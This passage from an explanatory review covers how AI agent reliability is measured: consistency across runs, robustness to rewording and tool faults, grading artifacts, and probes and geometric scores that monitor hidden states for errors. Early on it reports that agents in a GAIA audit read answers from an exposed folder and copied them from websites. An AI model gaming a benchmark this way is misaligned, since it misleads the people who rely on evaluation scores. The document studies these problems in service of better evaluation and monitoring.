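The researchers also injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into the agents' tool calls, with a probability of 20% per call. According to the published pseudocode, the testing software makes up to three attempts to recover from each fault, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail only 10.5% of the time, so a fault would reach the agent on about 2% of calls rather than 20%.

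After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the records of the runs, looked for rule violations and rated how serious they were. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may make mistakes as a judge. They also used only one scaffold (the program that gives the model its tools and instructions) for each benchmark, and another could produce different results.

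An audit of the GAIA scaffold found that agents had access to a folder containing the correct answers, and that many went straight to websites that hosted them. An agent that copies answers can look accurate and consistent. The team removed the answers from the folder and blocked the common websites before publishing the final results. They also corrected an error in the formula for outcome consistency.

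### Results on consistency

Outcome consistency was modest for all the models, and newer models did not reliably score higher. The table compares an early small model with two generations of OpenAI's models. The τ-bench figures come from the dashboard's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages, and the GAIA figures come from its *Benchmark* page.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Outcomes | Action frequency | Action order | Resources |
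|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2, GAIA | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on GAIA nearly doubled, but outcome consistency rose by only 0.02. On τ-bench, accuracy rose by 19 points and outcome consistency by 0.03. With only 26 tasks, a change of that size means little, because going from five successes to three on a single task would lower an agent's outcome consistency by 0.04.

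These scores are easier to interpret as the share of pairs of runs on the same task in which one run succeeds and the other fails. With five runs per task, that share is 0.625 × (1 − score). For GPT-5.5, it is about 11% on τ-bench and 25% on GAIA, so a user who asked the same GAIA question twice would get one right answer and one wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

Consistency scores should be read alongside accuracy. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash both scored 0.84 for consistency, but Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy was 12.9% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's was 79.2%. Claude 3 Haiku was consistent mainly because it usually failed.

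In every row of the table, the frequency of actions is more consistent than their order. Rabanser and colleagues found this pattern generally and concluded that agents choose similar types of action each time but vary in when they take them, which they see as a weakness in planning. But the two measures use different scales, and a change of order can be harmless, as in the example of the swapped policy check.

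Resource use varied more on GAIA than on τ-bench. GPT-5.5's resource score of 0.61 on GAIA corresponds to a standard deviation of about 50% of the mean, compared with about 17% on τ-bench. This is probably partly because a web search can lead an agent in many directions, while the airline's tools allow only a few. For most models, resource use also became less predictable as the GAIA questions got harder.

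### Small models and large ones

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Averaged over both benchmarks, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.85 for outcome consistency and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.81. In the previous generation, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.73 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.69. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs.

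Consistent failure is another possible explanation, but it does not fit all the cases. According to the dashboard's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash was slightly more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro on GAIA and only slightly less accurate on τ-bench. Its consistency can't come from failing more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro on both benchmarks, so consistent failure may have raised its consistency score.

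The pattern also depends on the measure. When actions and resources were included, Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more consistent than Gemini 3.5 Flash on both benchmarks. The results therefore give little reason to expect that size alone makes models consistent, but they do not show that larger models are generally worse. Models with extended reasoning were generally more reliable than those without it, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

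### Robustness, predictability and safety

Most agents kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed or data changed format, which may be partly because the fault test was mild. GPT-5.2 was an exception on GAIA, where it lost 38% of its accuracy under faults.

Paraphrases caused more trouble. On GAIA, the ratio of accuracy with paraphrases to ordinary accuracy ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Most leading models handled paraphrases well on τ-bench, where GPT-5.5 scored 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the tasks. An agent that slightly misreads an airline request still has few actions to choose from, but one that misreads a research question may pursue the wrong search for many steps.

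To assess predictability, the study measured calibration and the ability to tell successes from failures. Newer models, especially Anthropic's, were markedly better calibrated. On τ-bench, the average gap between stated confidence and success rate was 67 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku, 27 for GPT-5.2 and 11 for GPT-5.5. Most models were overconfident, but Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

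From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, stated confidence became better at separating successes from failures on τ-bench, where its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.72, but worse on GAIA, where it fell from 0.80 to 0.76. A company that wanted staff to review only the doubtful cases would need this separation more than good calibration.

Newer models also broke fewer rules. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of τ-bench tasks, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across the models. In the tasks where GPT-5.5 broke a rule, its worst violation was slightly above medium severity on average, scoring 0.6 on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a severe one as 1.

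### Whether reliability is falling behind

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. Their overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They measure predictability as 1 minus the Brier score, the average squared difference between an agent's confidence and its result (1 for success, 0 for failure). From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the overall score rose from 0.81 to 0.89 on τ-bench and from 0.72 to 0.79 on GAIA.

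These gains look small beside the gains in accuracy, partly because the scales differ. On GAIA, the least accurate of the 15 models had an accuracy of 12.9% but an overall reliability of 0.69, and the highest reliability was 0.85. A rise of 0.07 is therefore nearly half the range between the worst and best models. The evidence for a lag is stronger for outcome consistency than for overall reliability, because outcome consistency barely changed between the two OpenAI models.

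In their essay, written when the study covered 14 models, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list several ways they could be wrong. Their choice of measures is partly subjective, although they made it before running the experiments. Accuracy might also become high enough that inconsistency would not matter. They estimate that this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for agents that work alone on high-stakes tasks, and they doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach it. An agent with 99.9% accuracy on every task would have about a 90% chance of completing a task 100 times without failure, and at 99.999% the chance would be 99.9%.

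Reliability might be improving quickly, even if accuracy is improving faster. A straight line through the results Rabanser and colleagues had at the time would have reached perfect reliability within three years. They reject this projection because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much work as going from 90% to 99%. The scores they have published so far are too low to test this expectation.

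## The case for robustness: changing what should not matter

Tests of consistency repeat the same input, but real users almost never do. One airline customer writes "I'd like a refund for my cancelled flight" and another writes "flight cancelled, want my money back". The booking system may answer at once for the first customer and time out for the second. An agent could handle the first request correctly 100 times in a row and still fail on the second. People who put robustness first therefore test whether a system behaves the same under the changes it will meet in use. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, asks what share of bookings would succeed if an AI travel agent ran 1,000 times on varied phrasings of one request, with occasional faults in its tools.

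Robustness tests can also find errors without an answer key. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, which checks whether two outputs relate to each other as they should. If two wordings of a refund request should lead to the same database entry, but the agent pays one customer and refuses the other, at least one result is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know which. However, an agent that wrongly refuses both would pass, so most robustness benchmarks also use an answer key.

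### Kinds of perturbation

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sorts prompt changes into word-level edits, added context, padding and paraphrase. Gupta adds reordered instructions, corrections, different date formats and tool faults. The table applies these changes to a refund request.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Spelling and spacing | The customer types "refnud", or puts two spaces between words |
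| Paraphrase | "Please return my fare" replaces "I want a refund" |
| Irrelevant context | The customer describes the weather at the destination |
| Padding | Blank lines or quotation marks surround the request |
| Order | The booking number comes after the date instead of before it |
| Correction | "Flight 212, sorry, I mean 221" |
| Format | "Tomorrow" replaces a calendar date |
| Tool fault | The booking system times out |

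Different tool faults require different responses from the agent. After a timeout or a temporary limit on requests, the agent only has to try again. If the tool returns half a record or a renamed field, the agent has to notice that something is wrong. If the airline's account with a supplier has been suspended, retrying will not help, and the best result is an honest report of failure. So a tester has to decide in advance which result counts as correct for each fault.

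### The steps of a test

The tester starts with a set of tasks and generates variants of each, using simple rules (such as swapping two letters) or a language model that writes paraphrases. The tester then checks that each variant has the same correct answer as the original. If a paraphrase changed "refund" to "travel credit", an agent would be right to act differently.

Romanou and colleagues accept a variant if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and keeps all the information needed to reach it. A language model checked 100 samples for each combination of benchmark and perturbation. For the riskiest changes, such as typos and deleted words, three experts also labelled 35 samples per combination. Overall, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the necessary information. In some domains, testers can prove mathematically that the answer is unchanged, as in the benchmark DECOY.

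The tester then runs the system on the original tasks and the variants and compares the results. Each version needs several runs, because results can differ even when the wording stays the same. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, and they acknowledge that their figures for sensitivity to wording may include some of this variation.

### The accuracy ratio and its blind spot

The usual score for robustness is

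min(perturbed accuracy / baseline accuracy, 1)

Rabanser and colleagues used this ratio in their study of agents, where it fell as low as 0.66 for paraphrased research questions. It is easy to compute and explain, but it compares only averages. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks as first worded. After rewording, it fails ten of those and solves ten that it used to fail. It still solves 80, so its score is 1, although the result changed on 20 tasks. If it had solved 15 of the tasks it used to fail instead of ten, the ratio would be 1.06, which the cap would reduce to 1.

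A simple alternative is the flip rate, the share of tasks on which the result changes, which is 20% here. Romanou and colleagues use a measure that extends to any number of variants. They split the total variance in correctness into variance between tasks and variance between versions of the same task. The brittleness score is the share of the total that comes from differences between versions. For a task that the agent solves in a share p of its versions, the variance between versions is p(1 − p). In the example, 20 tasks have p = 0.5 and the other 80 have p = 0 or 1, so the variance between versions averages 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the brittleness score is 0.05 / 0.16, or 31%.

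Offsetting changes of this kind are common in real models. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. This text was irrelevant, so it should not have affected a robust model's answers. They ran each question 20 times without the text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts. Another language model graded the answers.

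Zhang and colleagues calculated how much the success rate changed on each question, then averaged the size of these changes, ignoring their direction, to get a measure they call instability. They also averaged the drop in success rate on the worst-affected 10% of questions. Because 20 runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate, both measures would be above zero even if the extra text had no effect. They estimated this excess by comparing random samples of the runs without extra text, and subtracted it.

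The table gives some of their results in percentage points, along with the accuracy ratio calculated from them. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

| Model and benchmark | Baseline accuracy | Average change | Accuracy ratio | Instability | Loss on worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPQA | 63.8 | +0.6 | 1.00 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
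| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2 | +8.5 | 1.00 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7 | −3.0 | 0.94 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest instability of any model on any of the four benchmarks, yet its accuracy ratio on GPQA would be perfect. By that ratio, Mistral Large 3 would lose only 6% of its score, but its success rate on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by more than 50 percentage points.

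The affected questions differed from model to model, and on MMLU-Pro the average correlation between two models' changes was zero. Removing a few confusing questions from the benchmark therefore could not fix the problem. A model's results tended to change more on questions where it was already uncertain, but this uncertainty did not predict whether the extra text would help or hurt.

Two models with the same flip rate can lose different amounts of accuracy. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) found that two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 Nano, each changed about 19.5% of their answers to health questions under one kind of perturbation. GPT-4.1 Nano lost 8 points of accuracy, while Qwen2.5-7B lost only 6 because more of its changes were from one wrong answer to another. A tester should therefore report how many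 correct answers became wrong and how many wrong answers became correct.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that tests repetition and variation together. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts that most people should find easy, arranged in 136 families of four. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 79 of the families include images and 57 are text only. The benchmark's name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

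*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes question families, each with a seed prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Changing the objects can change the correct answer, so many of these variations may be closely related questions rather than strict perturbations. A model that counts mugs correctly but miscounts plates is still unreliable for a user who expects it to be able to count.

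The main measure is family pass^4, the probability that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly on four runs each. All 16 answers must be correct, and the score is the average over families. DeepMind ran each prompt six times, without web search or code. If it used the counting formula for pass^k, a family with 23 correct answers out of 24 would score only one third, because the prompt with five correct answers in six runs has a pass^4 of C(5,4)/C(6,4) = 5/15.

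DeepMind tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on single runs and solved every family at least once, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on single runs and 92.4% on family pass^4. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on family pass^4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. Kelly and colleagues also compared each model's score for solving families at least once with its score for solving them every time. The difference was as small as 7.6 percentage points for one model and as large as 80.1 for another.

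Much of the drop from 97.8% to 92.4% is expected because the second test is stricter. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of getting each answer right, it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families, and an owner can avoid using the model on those families.

Most of the weaknesses involve images. Visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% of the total and miscounted objects for 23%. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text and symbols. The results therefore matter more for a system that reads photographs or screenshots than for a refund agent that works with text.

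### How DeepMind chose the questions

DeepMind's researchers selected prompts that had caused mistakes, so the set is not a random sample of easy questions. When they wrote the seed prompts in May and June 2026, they ran each one four times on five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They kept a prompt only if at least one model made at least one mistake. They also required that a failure have "Shock Value", meaning that it would look absurd in such a capable model.

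The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. Suppose researchers wrote 10,000 easy prompts and kept only the 200 on which the panel made mistakes. A new model that failed 10% of those 200 and solved all the rest would have a failure rate of 10% on the benchmark but 0.2% on the full set.

The rule also lets in some prompts that the panel nearly always solved. If each of the five models had a 99% chance of success on every run, the panel would still have an 18% chance of making at least one mistake in the 20 runs. The panel included two models each from Google and Anthropic but only one from OpenAI. If new models share the weaknesses of older ones from the same company, this could have slightly favoured OpenAI's new models.

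Human scores give some sense of how easy the prompts are. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed prompt in the final set correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The top models scored higher on single runs. A person with an independent 90.8% chance of getting each answer right would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time, although people who slip once through carelessness may do better when they concentrate.

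None of this is a flaw if the aim is to find failures and track progress on them. DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private so that developers can't train on them. It is also running a public competition until December 15 for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Rojas expects the winning entries to shape future versions, so the same kind of selection would continue.

### ReliabilityBench

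Humanity's First Exam covers single answers, without tools. ReliabilityBench tests agents and varies repetition, wording and tool faults together. Gupta combines them because an agent may handle each difficulty well on its own but fail when they coincide.

The benchmark has 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. In one task, the agent has to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a customer called Bob. A program then checks whether the database contains a confirmed reservation for Bob on the cheaper of two flights. Any sequence of actions that leads to this result counts as a success.

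Gupta defines a "reliability surface", R(k, ε, λ), as the average pass^k over tasks, where ε is the level of rewording and λ is the level of tool faults. At ε = 0.1, the test replaces words with synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the customer's conditions. At ε = 0.2, it adds paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections made partway through. At λ = 0.2, 15% to 20% of tool calls fail.

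The study compared two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, in two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, while Reflexion adds a step in which the agent reviews its failures. Each model completed 480 runs, covering three levels of rewording and two levels of faults, with two runs of each combination. Another 320 runs compared types of fault.

Rewording lowered the success rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 96.9% to 88.1%, and that of GPT-4o from 95.0% to 88.8%. Rewording and faults together lowered Gemini's success rate to 84.0%. Faults lowered the ReAct agent's score by 7.5 points and the Reflexion agent's by 10. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and Reflexion from 35 of 52.

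The effect of rewording is based on a reasonable number of failures. Gemini failed in five of 160 runs with the original wording and 19 of 160 at the highest level of rewording. But all of these runs come from the same 20 tasks, so they are not independent. Some other conclusions are based on differences of only a few runs. Gupta finds that limits on requests do the most damage of any fault, with a success rate of 93.8% compared with 98.8% for timeouts. Each fault was tested in 80 runs, so request limits caused five failures and timeouts caused one. ReAct's lead over Reflexion under the heaviest rewording, 90.0% to 86.3%, is a difference of three runs.

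Gupta also concludes that single-run success rates overstate reliability by 20% to 40%, and advises developers whose agent scores 90% on a benchmark to expect 70% to 80% in production. The published results do not support numbers that large, because the biggest drop, from 96.9% to 84.0%, is 13 points. Both models are also several generations old, so the design of the test is more useful than its scores.

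### Is the model or the grading at fault?

Any test of robustness depends on how the tester decides which answers are correct. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier studies blamed models for what was largely a fault in the grading. Suppose the answer key has "New York City" and a reworded prompt leads the model to write "NYC". A program that compares the two strings would mark the answer wrong, and the tester would conclude that the new wording had confused the model. Another common method, used for multiple-choice questions, takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, which may differ from the answer a user would see.

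Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The templates varied the instructions and the answer format, such as letters or numbers for the options, but not the questions. The researchers graded the answers twice, first by the conventional methods and then with a language model as judge, which was given the question, the correct answer and the response.

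The choice of grader made a large difference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's small model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under conventional grading, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open-weight models also became more stable, with the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when the order is always the same, rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions produced rankings about as stable as the judge's.

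This is good evidence that average accuracy depends less on wording than researchers had thought. But like the accuracy ratio, the standard deviation of accuracy misses changes that cancel out, when some answers go from correct to incorrect and others from incorrect to correct. Hua and colleagues' human study suggests that many did cancel out. For each benchmark, people graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The answers were all correct or all incorrect on 73% of the questions. At least one template changed the result on the other 27%, and on 48% of the GPQA questions.

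Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates matter little. That is a fair reading for any single rewording, but the figures are less reassuring for a service that receives thousands of wordings of the same request. If each template had an independent 2.6% chance of changing the result, the result would change at least once in 12 tries for about 27% of questions.

Zhang and colleagues also used a language model to grade answers, so rigid string matching can't explain the flips they found. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for generating perturbations, reports that swapping easily confused words changed about fifty answers per model on ARC-Challenge but left average accuracy almost the same. This result is more open to Hua and colleagues' objection, because the paper scored models by the probability of each option, one of the methods they criticise.

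Romanou and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion. In their tests, perturbations lowered average performance by up to about 21%, and a single perturbation changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases. But when separated by type of change, their results are closer to those of Hua and colleagues. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 0.4 points to the most harmful paraphrase and 6.5 to the most harmful word-level change, such as typos or altered spacing. The small model Llama 3.1 8B lost nothing to paraphrases, 9.4 points to word-level changes and 21.6 to padding. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, was an exception to the small effect of paraphrases, which lowered its score by 5.7 points.

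Both studies find that paraphrases written by a language model usually do little harm to average accuracy. Romanou and colleagues suggest that such paraphrases may make questions easier by standardising the language. Real customers make typos, so a test that uses only clean paraphrases could overstate robustness. However, Romanou and colleagues asked the models to answer with a letter, so strict grading could account for part of the loss in accuracy if a perturbation led a model to reply in some other form.

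A language model used as a judge may also be sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of 880 items, warns that a judge can agree well with people on average while changing its verdict on individual items. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reworded a judge's instructions on ten questions, with 20 trials each, and the majority verdict changed on several of them. This does little to weaken Hua and colleagues' argument. They kept the judge's instructions nearly constant while varying the models' prompts, a second judge gave almost the same results, and comparing an answer with a key is easier than rating its quality.

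For agents, the tester can often avoid string-matching errors by checking the final state of a database, as Gupta did in ReliabilityBench. String matching therefore can't explain the drop of about nine points when the tasks were reworded.

The newest models seem less sensitive, at least on simple questions. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models 20 short factual questions in three framings, such as a neutral one, a promised reward or a threat of punishment, and frontier models did extremely well. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 was the most stable across the four benchmarks among the models they tested without reasoning. They also found that more reasoning reduced the effect of irrelevant text but did not remove it.

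## The case for monitoring internal states while the model runs

Accuracy tests need known answers, and stability tests need repeated runs. An airline whose agent is handling a live refund request usually has neither, because nobody has recorded the correct result for that customer and running the agent five times could issue five refunds. But a model computes hidden states whenever it produces text. Advocates of internal monitoring argue that operators should use these states because they are available on every request, before the model answers. If the states indicate a likely error, the operator can stop the agent before it acts.

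A monitor can also help identify which requests failed. From a benchmark success rate of 95%, the airline can expect about five failures in 100 requests, but it can't tell which five. If a monitor flagged ten of the 100 requests, including four of the five failures, staff could find those four by checking only the flagged requests.

Researchers have tried three kinds of monitor. Probes learn from labelled examples what hidden states look like when a model makes an error. Geometric measures use the overall shape of the hidden states and need no training. Dynamical measures follow how the states change from one step to the next.

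### How a probe works

To build a probe, an engineer runs the model on many prompts and saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. Someone labels each answer as right or wrong. The engineer trains a classifier to predict the label from the hidden state, then uses a separate set of labelled answers to choose the score that will trigger an alarm.

The classifier is usually linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

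s = w·h + b

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns this sum, s, into a probability of error. A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, but suppose it had two, 1.5 and −0.5, with weights of 2 and 1 and a constant of −1. The sum would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability of error would be 82%. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) typically flags an answer if s is above zero, meaning the probability of error is above 50%.

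How early the monitor can act depends on which token's internal state it reads. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes detection before the model starts its answer from detection after it has processed the answer. An early warning can prevent the mistake, but a late one can take the answer into account.

A probe requires correct answers only during training, when someone has to label thousands of examples once. After that, it can score requests whose correct answers nobody knows, provided that they resemble the training examples.

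### From true and false statements to live text

Azaria and Mitchell showed in 2023 that a classifier trained on hidden states could separate true statements from false ones. Their detector, SAPLMA, learned from labelled examples. Other methods, such as CCS and HaloScope, train probes without labels, according to *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025).

Semantic entropy probes, introduced in 2024, also don't need known correct answers. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers to one question differ in meaning. Calculating it takes several runs per question, which adds a lot of computation on live traffic. The probes need this sampling only during training, when they learn to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single run. They detected errors slightly less well than the sampling they replaced. Like sampling, they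 are not suited to flagging a model that is consistently wrong, because they predict only how much its answers differ.

Much of this early work dealt with short answers that were either right or wrong as a whole, but a long answer usually mixes correct and incorrect details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) therefore built probes that score every token as the model writes it. They looked for hallucinations, meaning plausible but false content, and concentrated on entities such as names, dates and citations, which have clear boundaries.

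To get labels, the researchers had each model write detailed answers to thousands of factual questions. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and marked each entity in the answers as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two groups as hallucinations.

An error may take up only part of an entity, such as the final digits in "born in 2002". The researchers therefore changed the training target during training. At first, the probe had to classify every token correctly. Later, only the highest-scoring token in each entity counted, so the probe did well if at least one token in a false entity scored high and every token in a correct entity scored low.

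Obeso and colleagues tested two probes. The linear probe leaves the model unchanged. Training the LoRA probe also trains small additions to the model's weights, which makes errors easier to detect but can change what the model writes. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B. "Errors caught" is the share of errors the probe flagged with the threshold set to flag 10% of correct items.

| Test | Linear: AUROC | Linear: errors caught | LoRA: AUROC | LoRA: errors caught |
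|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.87 | 65% | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.87 | 65% | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.95 | 86% | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.86 | 69% | 0.88 | 65% |

The probes outperformed the output-side signals in the study's long-form tests. Their results on mathematics are the most surprising, because the researchers had trained them only on entities. This suggests they had learned something more general about errors than how to recognize false names. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower in AUROC on long answers than probes trained on long ones, regardless of the number of training examples.

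Errors in the labels limit both the probes' accuracy and how well it can be measured. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with the labels on 84% of them. In another check, the researchers inserted 904 known errors into passages based on Wikipedia. The labelling process found 81% of these errors, but it also flagged 16% of the entities they had left unchanged. Some of the probes' apparent false alarms may therefore be real errors that the labels missed, and some of their apparent successes may be mistakes they share with the labels.

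Looking for false entities also misses errors in how real entities are related. If the refund agent tells a customer that flight 212 was cancelled when the cancelled flight was 221, both flight numbers are real. The researchers acknowledge this limit, although their labelling process sometimes marked a whole phrase when it could not attribute the error to one entity.

### From a score to an alarm

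Obeso and colleagues also tried using their probes to stop a model in the middle of an answer. They gave Llama-3.3-70B short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. Whenever a token's score passed a threshold, the system replaced the answer with a statement such as "I don't know". Without the monitor, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lowering the threshold raised the share of attempted answers that were right, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The researchers concluded that the method was not yet practical where users expect both accuracy and helpfulness.

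A high AUROC can hide this problem because it averages over all thresholds, while an operator has to choose one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) examined monitors for language-model agents. The standard for a useful monitor, set in advance, was catching at least 80% of the events it was meant to detect. The threshold had to keep false alarms within a limit of 5% or 10%. On one test set, a monitor that combined hidden states with observable signals had an AUROC of 0.96 but caught only 64% of the events at the 5% limit and 74% at the 10% limit. On 762 new requests from another test set, a monitor that used hidden states alone had an AUROC of 0.94 and caught 71% and 77% at the same limits.

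Part of the shortfall came from a cautious threshold. With a false alarm budget of 5%, the monitor raised false alarms only 1.8% of the time on the new requests, so a lower threshold would have caught more events. But a tester has to leave some margin to guarantee a limit on false alarms from a finite sample. In the same study, a threshold with a 10% target and no guarantee caught 81% of events, but its false alarm rate was 11.4%.

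A probe also depends on the exact model that produced its training data, because new weights produce new hidden states. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) trained probes to sort prompts by safety-relevant labels, updated the models and applied the probes unchanged. One common update is quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. In 480 comparisons, it lowered the median AUROC by only 0.002 and caused a large drop in 1.5% of cases. The damage varied with the type of update and monitor, so an operator would have to retest the probe after each update.

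### The geometry of hidden states

Some methods look for signs of error by a calculation on the hidden states, without any training. INSIDE, published in 2024, samples several answers to the same question and represents each by a vector taken from the model's hidden states. The more the answers differ in meaning, the more the vectors spread out, and INSIDE treats a wide spread as a sign of error. It measures the spread with the eigenvalues of the vectors' covariance matrix, each of which gives the variance along one direction. Because it compares meanings through the hidden states, it does not have to match the wording of the answers. But it needs several runs per request, whereas one of the main advantages of internal monitoring is that it can work from a single run.

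Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, proposed a measure that needs only one pass of a text through the model. They place the hidden states of all its tokens at one layer side by side in a matrix and calculate the matrix's singular values. These describe how strongly the hidden states extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions, in order from the largest, σ₁, to the smallest. The D-Score is the number of directions that are nearly as strong as the first:

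D = the number of singular values σᵢ for which σ₁/σᵢ ≤ τ

The tolerance τ is a number above 1 that the user chooses. If the singular values are 10, 6, 4 and 1 and τ is 3, the ratios of the largest value to each value are 1, 1.67, 2.5 and 10. Three of these ratios are below τ, so the D-Score is 3. The detector flags the text if its D-Score is above a chosen limit. Multiplying every hidden state by the same number would not change the score, because it depends only on ratios.

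The idea behind the D-Score is that a text the model can support follows one coherent interpretation, so the model's hidden states stay close to a few directions. If the text contains a claim that conflicts with information in the model, the hidden states may also represent that information, which adds directions. Raimondi and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, the score rises by at least q if the conflict adds q directions that are strong enough and perpendicular to all the existing ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models represent conflicts in this way.

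They tested the score on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, using two sets of texts with hallucinations marked by people. FAVA-Annotation covers general factual errors, and the part of RAGTruth they used covers summaries with claims that the source does not support. The AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.67 on FAVA-Annotation and from 0.57 to 0.62 on RAGTruth. With false alarms held near 5%, the detector caught 12% to 18% of the texts with hallucinations.

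These results are weak for a monitor, although the score had a higher AUROC than the other simple scores in the study. They may also overstate its performance, because the researchers reported the best-performing layer for each model. An operator would have to choose the layer, tolerance and limit in advance using labelled examples, so even this method needs some correct answers. The models were also reading existing texts rather than writing their own, so it is unclear how well the score works on a model's own answers.

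Text length could account for some of the signal. A ten-token text can't score above 10, because its matrix has ten columns and therefore at most ten non-zero singular values. Longer texts can score higher, and they also have more room for errors. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that the score may partly reflect length and complexity, and recommend comparing texts of similar length.

In another experiment, they asked each model directly whether each text contained a hallucination, then removed the hallucinated texts that the model had failed to recognise. For Llama-3-8B, the D-Score's AUROC on the remaining 118 texts rose to 0.73. This fits their theory, since a conflict can arise only if the model has the relevant knowledge. But it also means the D-Score did best on errors that the operator could have found by asking the model.

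### Lyapunov exponents

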